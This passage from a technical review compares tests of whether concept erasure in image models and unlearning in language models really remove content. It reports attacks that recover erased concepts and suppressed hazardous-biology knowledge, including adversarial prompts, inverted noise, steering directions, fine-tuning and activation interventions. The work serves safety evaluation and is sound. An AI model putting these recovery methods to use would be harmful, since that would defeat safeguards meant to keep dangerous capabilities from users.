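The completion test has a milder version of the same problem. After ten steps, the original model may already have drawn the outline of a church, so the erased model only has to fill it in. For STEREO, running the original model for five more steps raised accuracy from 3.2 to 21.2 percent. But a partial image isn't enough by itself, because models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors rarely completed it.

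### Added noise and classifier guidance

Another test adds extra random noise during sampling, so that generation moves further from its usual path. It uses neither pictures of the concept nor the original model. Compared with an ordinary random sampler, it raised accuracy from 13.0 to 27.7 percent for ESD-u, from 20.4 to 30.7 percent for ESD-x, and from 16.9 to 21.9 percent for UCE. In some cases it recovered churches when both kinds of optimised input had failed.

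Part of this gain probably comes from repeated attempts. For each prompt, the researchers generated 24 images and used CLIP to pick the one closest to the concept. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) later ran the test with one image per attempt, and it succeeded in only 4 percent of cases on average. However, they used different concepts and a partly different set of erasure methods.

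Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives an erased concept a nonzero chance of returning. The proof assumes that the model still contains a weak signal of the concept after erasure, so it isn't evidence that the signal exists. The chance could also be far too small to matter.

The final version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds a test with classifier guidance, using a small network trained to detect the erased concept in noisy latents. An online summary of the paper gives accuracies of 47.8 percent for ESD-x, 45.6 percent for UCE, 30.2 percent for task vectors and 3.7 percent for gradient ascent. When noise was also added, accuracy rose to 73.3 percent for ESD-x and 75.6 percent for UCE, but only to 4.1 percent for gradient ascent.

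The classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it could also contribute to the concept's reappearance. However, its gradient can only steer the image, and the diffusion model has to generate it. The large difference between UCE and gradient ascent suggests that the edited models differ in what they can still generate. Lu and colleagues conclude that most current methods rely on avoidance.

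### Noise recovered from a picture

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of input: text prompts, learned embeddings, and starting noise recovered from an image. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes, and used an object detector to count how often each reappeared. The erasure method Receler includes adversarial prompts in its training.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
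|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Training against adversarial prompts evidently protects against them. A harder test used recovered noise, which a program finds by running a deterministic sampler backward from a finished picture to the noise that would produce it. With access to the erased model and an empty prompt, testers brought the concept back in over 90 percent of images for methods without adversarial training.

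Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, likewise found starting noise from which erased models generate high-quality images of the erased concept, and they conclude that the information persists in the model. A high reproduction rate alone is weak evidence for this. The noise acts partly as a compressed copy of the original picture, so if the sampling process can be reversed accurately enough, it will reproduce that picture whether or not the model could have generated the concept without it.

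Recovered noise matters in practice because many image-editing programs start from it. Weng and colleagues propose a defence that finds the regions where the concept is forming and replaces them with fresh noise partway through sampling. The defence reduced reproduction of the concept by up to 40 percent in the hardest setting. But it needs the unerased model to find those regions, so it suits a hosted service better than a public release of the weights.

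### Adding directions from the original model

Researchers can use steering vectors to test for an erased concept inside the network. SAE-Audit, a method by Shi and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions associated with the concept in the original model, then adds them to the erased model's activations without changing the prompt or the weights.

A single activation usually reflects many properties of an image at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activation h as a sum of a few features from a long learned list:

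z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e computes a strength for every feature. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training brings ĥ close to h by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖². Shi and colleagues used K = 32 and four times as many features as the activation has numbers, so an activation with 1,280 numbers would have 5,120 features, with at most 32 active at once. Because so few are active, a single feature is often easier to interpret than a single number in the activation.

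The researchers trained the autoencoders only on the original model. They then compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and looked for features that respond to the cat in the original model but less so after erasure. They added a weighted sum of these features to the erased model's activations. The sum is the same for every prompt, so it is an ordinary steering vector. As a control, they applied the same strengths to randomly chosen features.

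SAE-Audit covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives some of the results, as the share of test images in which a detector found the concept. The directions came from different scenes than the test images. Without them, the detector found the concept in none of the erased models' images, and with random features it found the concept in at most 6 percent in these rows.

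| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 94% | 55% | 78% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% | 4% | 55% |

Objects and nudity returned much more often than most styles and copyrighted characters. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its own features outperformed random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations of an erasure method with an object or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 with a style, character or logo.

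These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers ran each test twice, with two rules for choosing layers, and the table shows the better result. One rule recovered the concept in 22 of 67 combinations and the other in 37, while taking the better result for each combination gives 40. Results on the test images had also influenced some choices in the method. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, with the direction fixed beforehand, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15 percent). That is far below the 76 percent in the table and below the researchers' own threshold, though the detector found no cats when random features were used.

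A detector can also accept fragments of a concept, and some images contained cat fur but no cat. The bicycle images counted as complete recoveries often showed repeated frames instead of the person the prompt asked for. Human ratings are better evidence here than detector scores. In a small sample generated after UCE had erased the cat concept, three raters found both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 steered images, and in 1 of 20 images made with random features.

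The zeros for Monet don't prove that his style is gone. When the researchers added the plain difference between mean activations instead of the sparse features, the brushwork of Monet, Van Gogh and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner came back. Across all four styles and the erasure methods tested on them, this simpler direction succeeded in 37 percent of images, compared with 24 percent for the sparse features. For objects, it succeeded in 20 percent, compared with 68 percent for the sparse features.

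### Does the added direction supply the concept?

Because the direction comes from a model that can draw cats, adding it might restore that ability to the erased model instead of revealing that the model still has it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the direction can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The controls address only part of the objection. Random features averaged 2 percent and directions for the wrong concept 4 percent, so a change of the same size isn't enough unless it has the right content, but this doesn't establish where that content was stored. The result shows that the erased model's remaining layers can still turn a "cat" direction into a picture of a cat, not that the model could produce the direction by itself.

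ESD-x and UCE leave most of those layers unchanged, so recovery after these two edits is unsurprising. Cats and fire hydrants returned much less often after ESD-u, but bicycles did not follow this pattern. A stronger control would add the same direction to a model of the same design trained without images of cats. If that model also produced cats, the test would provide little evidence about what remains after erasure.

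The method is also less established on newer models. In a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, the detector found an erased dog breed in 11 of 48 steered images and in 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Recovery after ordinary fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a downloaded image model for purposes unrelated to the erased concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that erased concepts often return with considerable visual fidelity after minimal adaptation. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, which can't supply the concept.

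Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion, then taught the edited model to draw a particular dog from four pictures. They used three common methods: DreamBooth, which ties a new subject to a word; a low-rank adapter; and Custom Diffusion. The table shows how often guns appeared. ResAlign is a 2025 method that takes later fine-tuning into account during erasure, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method.

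| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After a low-rank adapter | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Fine-tuning on pictures of a dog thus undid part of ESD's erasure. All the rates are multiples of 2 percent, which is consistent with 50 test images per rate, so the smaller differences may be noise. The effect was larger with adversarial prompts. One such attack succeeded against ESD 20 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 46 to 60 percent afterward. For SHACE, the rate rose from 10 percent to between 16 and 22 percent. But a different attack became less successful against ESD after fine-tuning.

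SHACE uses almost the same training target as ESD but leaves some attention heads unchanged. Heads are the attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel, each with its own part of the weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on unrelated subjects and ranked the heads by how little their outputs changed. When an erased model is fine-tuned, the outputs of these stable heads tend to end up closer to the original model's than those of other heads. Fine-tuning might therefore undo an erasure stored in stable heads, so SHACE freezes the 30 most stable ones and makes the edit elsewhere.

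Freezing heads clearly helped, but the evidence that their stability is the reason is weaker. With no frozen heads, the rate for guns rose from 0 to 34 percent after DreamBooth. It rose from 0 to 6 percent with the 30 most stable heads frozen, from 2 to 4 percent with 30 random heads, and from 0 to 4 percent with the 30 least stable, so all three sets did about equally well on this measure. Choosing stable heads mattered more for adversarial prompts. After fine-tuning, these succeeded in 16 percent of cases with the most stable heads frozen, compared with 42 percent for random heads and 38 percent for the least stable, but most of that gap already existed before fine-tuning.

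SHACE didn't noticeably reduce image quality. Its FID before fine-tuning was 32.05, compared with 32.76 for ESD. But Li and colleagues don't guarantee that a concept will stay erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on pictures of it, and they describe this as an unsolved problem for all methods that edit the weights.

### A more robust method and its cost

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trace part of ESD's weakness to its use of a single word for the concept being erased. After they erased "nudity" with ESD, the model's noise predictions for "naked" also changed considerably, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less. An adversarial prompt can exploit what remains of these related meanings.

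AEGIS replaces the word with two embeddings that it updates throughout training. One, c*, imitates an adversarial prompt by making the edited model behave as the original did for the erased concept. The other, c′, is meant to lie near the centre of the whole group of related meanings. The training loss is ESD's with these two embeddings in place of the concept's name:

L = ‖ε_tuned(xₜ, c*, t) − [ε_uncond − η(ε(xₜ, c′, t) − ε_uncond)]‖²

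To protect other concepts, AEGIS partly removes the component of any update that would move the weights further from their original values. It doesn't need a list of concepts to preserve.

The next table shows the success rates for nudity of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, two programs that search for adversarial prompts. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
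|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 17.43 | 0.303 |

SalUn resisted the attacks nearly as well as AEGIS but doubled the FID. AEGIS raised the FID by only 0.73 and lowered the CLIP score by 0.008. These changes are small compared with the damage from gradient ascent and STEREO in Lu and colleagues' tests. However, FID and CLIP scores on general prompts can miss harm to closely related concepts.

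The new embedding c′ accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate test, adding it to ordinary ESD lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.1 to 26.1 percent. But all the attacks in these comparisons work through the prompt, so they don't test whether nudity would return after fine-tuning or a change to the activations.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts. The method calculates what one cross-attention block would output if the concept's features were suppressed, then trains the block to produce that output directly. On SDXL-Turbo, its rate of successful erasure was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method tested. The edit doesn't slow generation, whereas three methods that act during sampling increased running time by 14 to 126 percent. The paper's threat model covers users who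 write adversarial prompts or remove external safety modules. Under this model, the provider isn't responsible for fine-tuning or any other later change to the weights.

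## Tests of removal in language models, set beside the image results

A steering vector doesn't change a language model's weights, so its effect ends as soon as the program stops adding it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing information from language models, notes that such methods preserve general ability but may only suppress the output and leave the representation intact. The proof that linear erasure works covers only linear predictors and only the activations that the method edits. Unlearning changes the weights, and its developers often claim that the model no longer has the knowledge at all. Most independent tests have examined that claim.

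### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE gives the activations the same mean with and without the concept, so no linear predictor of the concept has a lower squared error than a constant guess. Suppose an activation has two numbers. With the concept it is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), each half the time, and without the concept it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups already have a mean of (0, 0), so the activations have no covariance with the concept and LEACE leaves them unchanged. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 with the concept and −1 without it. A small neural network can learn this rule and detect the concept every time.

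The same limit applies to projecting out a steering vector, which Gaintseva and colleagues treat as a special case of LEACE. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so in principle they could use whatever information linear erasure leaves behind. *LEACE* argues, however, that nonlinear erasure may not be necessary in practice, because networks seem to store many features linearly.

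Tests on real activations give some reason for doubt. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from language models' representations of people's biographies. A nonlinear classifier could still partly recover it after earlier erasure methods, including nonlinear ones. Their own method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of dependence called HSIC, which they estimate from n examples as

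HSIC = (1/n²) · Tr(KHLH).

K contains the similarities between every pair of activations, L contains the similarities between their labels, and H subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity functions, the exact value is zero only if the activations and labels are independent. In the example above, HSIC would detect the product. Obliviator hid gender better than the earlier methods, but stronger erasure also removed more of the information needed for other tasks, such as predicting profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) cautions that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

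### Testing whether facts remain in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Take a question that nobody can answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

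I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the correct answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and ask it about the remaining fifth. The retraining facts don't reveal the others, so if the model can now answer questions about the others, they must still have been in the weights. The main tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and covered three unlearning methods: Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), gradient ascent on the unwanted facts combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers.

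For facts learned during pretraining, the unlearned models' accuracy after retraining was at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because both accuracies include lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70 percent on four-option questions, an unlearned model at 88 percent of that would score 61.6 percent, and its margin above chance would be about 81 percent of the original's. In one test, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25 percent, and retraining still brought back much of the unwanted knowledge.

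The result was different when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented facts, in this case random birthdays, and then tried to remove them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery ratio stayed below 35 percent. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially, so tests that use them can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is. Low recovery also doesn't prove removal, because unlearning might hide each fact separately, and retraining on some facts then wouldn't uncover the rest.

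Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, studied a single model in more depth, a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter novels. GPT-4 scored the model's familiarity with the books by judging its continuations of Harry Potter passages, and this score fell by 77 percent. But the score depends on names and terms from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. On trivia questions, the edited model did nearly as well as the original, and even better when it had to write short answers. Fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the novels brought familiarity close to its original level, although those sentences could also have taught the model some of the missing terms.

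### Attacks on inputs, activations and weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tried to recover it with five attacks through the prompt and six that change activations or weights. Rohit Gandikota, a coauthor, developed Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing gives 25 percent. The last column is a score out of 10 for the quality of written answers. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. TAR is designed to resist fine-tuning.

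| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before the attacks, ELM seemed to have removed the knowledge almost perfectly, but the best attack recovered all the lost accuracy. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test on another model, fine-tuning had recovered only about a third of it. Only TAR resisted the attacks well, and it left the model barely able to write. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The model can hardly have learned so much biology from one step, so most of the knowledge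 must still have been there.

Fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge even when the training text is unrelated to the removed topic. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes tests by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that people who adapt a public model for a harmless purpose can therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

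Łucki and colleagues also restored the knowledge without changing the weights, by intervening on the activations. This raised biosecurity accuracy after RMU to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. The result is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights, because an intervention that is the same for every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of them.

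### What internal probes can miss

Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answers to Harry Potter questions from the model's activations. For easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the edited model as on the original, so that knowledge remained accessible after the edit. But in Gandikota and colleagues' tests, probes for hazardous knowledge did little better than chance after RMU or ELM. Fine-tuning can still bring back much of the knowledge after either method. Deeb and Roger explain that a probe detects only the information that reaches the activations, while the weights may hold more.

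A successful probe can also be misleading. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text with medical content removed. These models answered medical questions badly, but linear probes distinguished medical words from other words almost as well in them as in a model trained on the unfiltered text. Recognising that a text is about medicine takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it.

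### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about hazardous biology. Their filter searches each document for suspicious terms from a list. The strong version removes every document that contains at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passes these documents to a classifier before removing any. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

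The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing safeguards added after training can withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge. Attacks on the activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to score each answer separately. The researchers suspect that these attacks mainly taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests.

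Filtering has other weaknesses. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run many thousands, although good training data may be hard to obtain. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

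Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on how developers filter and what they measure. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the removal of individual medical tokens from the training data took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtering alone gave even less protection. They measured how much text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on filtered documents, needed only 100,000 tokens. Adding RMU raised this to 150,000, and removing individual tokens instead of documents raised it to 230,000. Predicting medical text partly means picking up its vocabulary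 and style, which probably takes less training than learning specialised facts, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that of O'Brien and colleagues.

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines document filtering with gradient ascent throughout pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one gradient ascent step on medical documents. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. In Lu and colleagues' image tests, gradient ascent on a finished model had badly damaged other concepts. Ordinary training between DETER's ascent steps may prevent much of this damage.

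In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) try to confine unwanted knowledge to a known part of the network during pretraining, so that developers can remove that part afterward. Undoing the removal took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as undoing RMU. All these methods require control over pretraining, so they are little help to a developer who already has a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that pretraining also takes large datasets and a great deal of computation.

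### The two fields compared

| Test | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input | Prompts recover some knowledge | Prompts and learned embeddings often recover concepts |
| Internal probe | Probes find Harry Potter answers, but few hazardous facts after RMU or ELM | No close counterpart in the main recovery tests |
| Activation intervention | Full recovery after RMU in one test | Objects and nudity often return, styles and characters less often |
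| Fine-tuning | Fast recovery, sometimes with unrelated text | Partial recovery with unrelated pictures |
| Filtered data | Strong resistance for specialised facts, less in some other tests | Filtering reduced nudity, but with no comparable test of resistance to fine-tuning |

The clearest agreement between the two fields is that success with ordinary prompts is weak evidence of what remains in the model. Resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. In *BARRIER* (2026), an image study, prompt attacks on the AdvUnlearn method recovered nudity at most 3.4 percent of the time, but learned embeddings did so 66.3 percent of the time. Representation rerouting shows a similar gap in language models, with 28 percent accuracy after the best prompt attack and 66 percent after the best attack on activations or weights. Part of the apparent difference between the fields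 comes from terminology, because Che and colleagues count changes to embeddings as tampering with the model, while image researchers usually treat a learned embedding as an input.

Fine-tuning on unrelated material weakens erasure in both language and image models, though the effect was smaller in the image tests. Activation interventions are harder to compare because a direction taken from an unedited image model might itself supply part of the concept. Łucki and colleagues' test on a language model largely avoids this problem.

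Deeb and Roger's design has no obvious equivalent among the image tests. To adapt it, researchers could erase 100 artists' styles from an image model, retrain the model on pictures by 80 of those artists and check whether the other 20 styles return, provided the two groups' styles don't overlap much. Image researchers also lack a close match for O'Brien and colleagues' pairs of models, which differ mainly in whether their training data included the unwanted topic. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 don't qualify because they differ in more than how their data was filtered.

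The language and image percentages have different baselines, because guessing gets about 25 percent of four-option questions right, whereas an image model rarely draws a church by chance. Corrected for guessing, ELM's 38 percent after the best prompt attack is (38 − 25)/(70 − 25), or about 29 percent of the original accuracy above chance. Even this correction doesn't make the results comparable. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biosecurity questions. An image model has to produce the concept itself, though a detector may accept a fragment of it. One recognisable picture is also enough to show that an image model can still draw a concept, but a language model that answers one question correctly may not have retained hundreds of other facts about the topic.

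### When suppression is enough

Not every use requires removal. If a company runs a model on its own servers, users can change the prompt but not the activations or weights, so the prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' table matter most. Representation rerouting held accuracy under those attacks to 28 percent, close to chance. The company can also filter requests and answers. Deeb and Roger agree that safety may only require making information hard enough to access.

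They caution that nobody can try every possible prompt, so developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists them. Tests that change the weights can help. For 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 unlearned models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might recover. It becomes a direct threat if the company lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone steals the weights.

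Data filtering can also be useful for hosted models. Its main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this to give trusted researchers a model connected to a database of sensitive biology, while withholding the database from everyone else.
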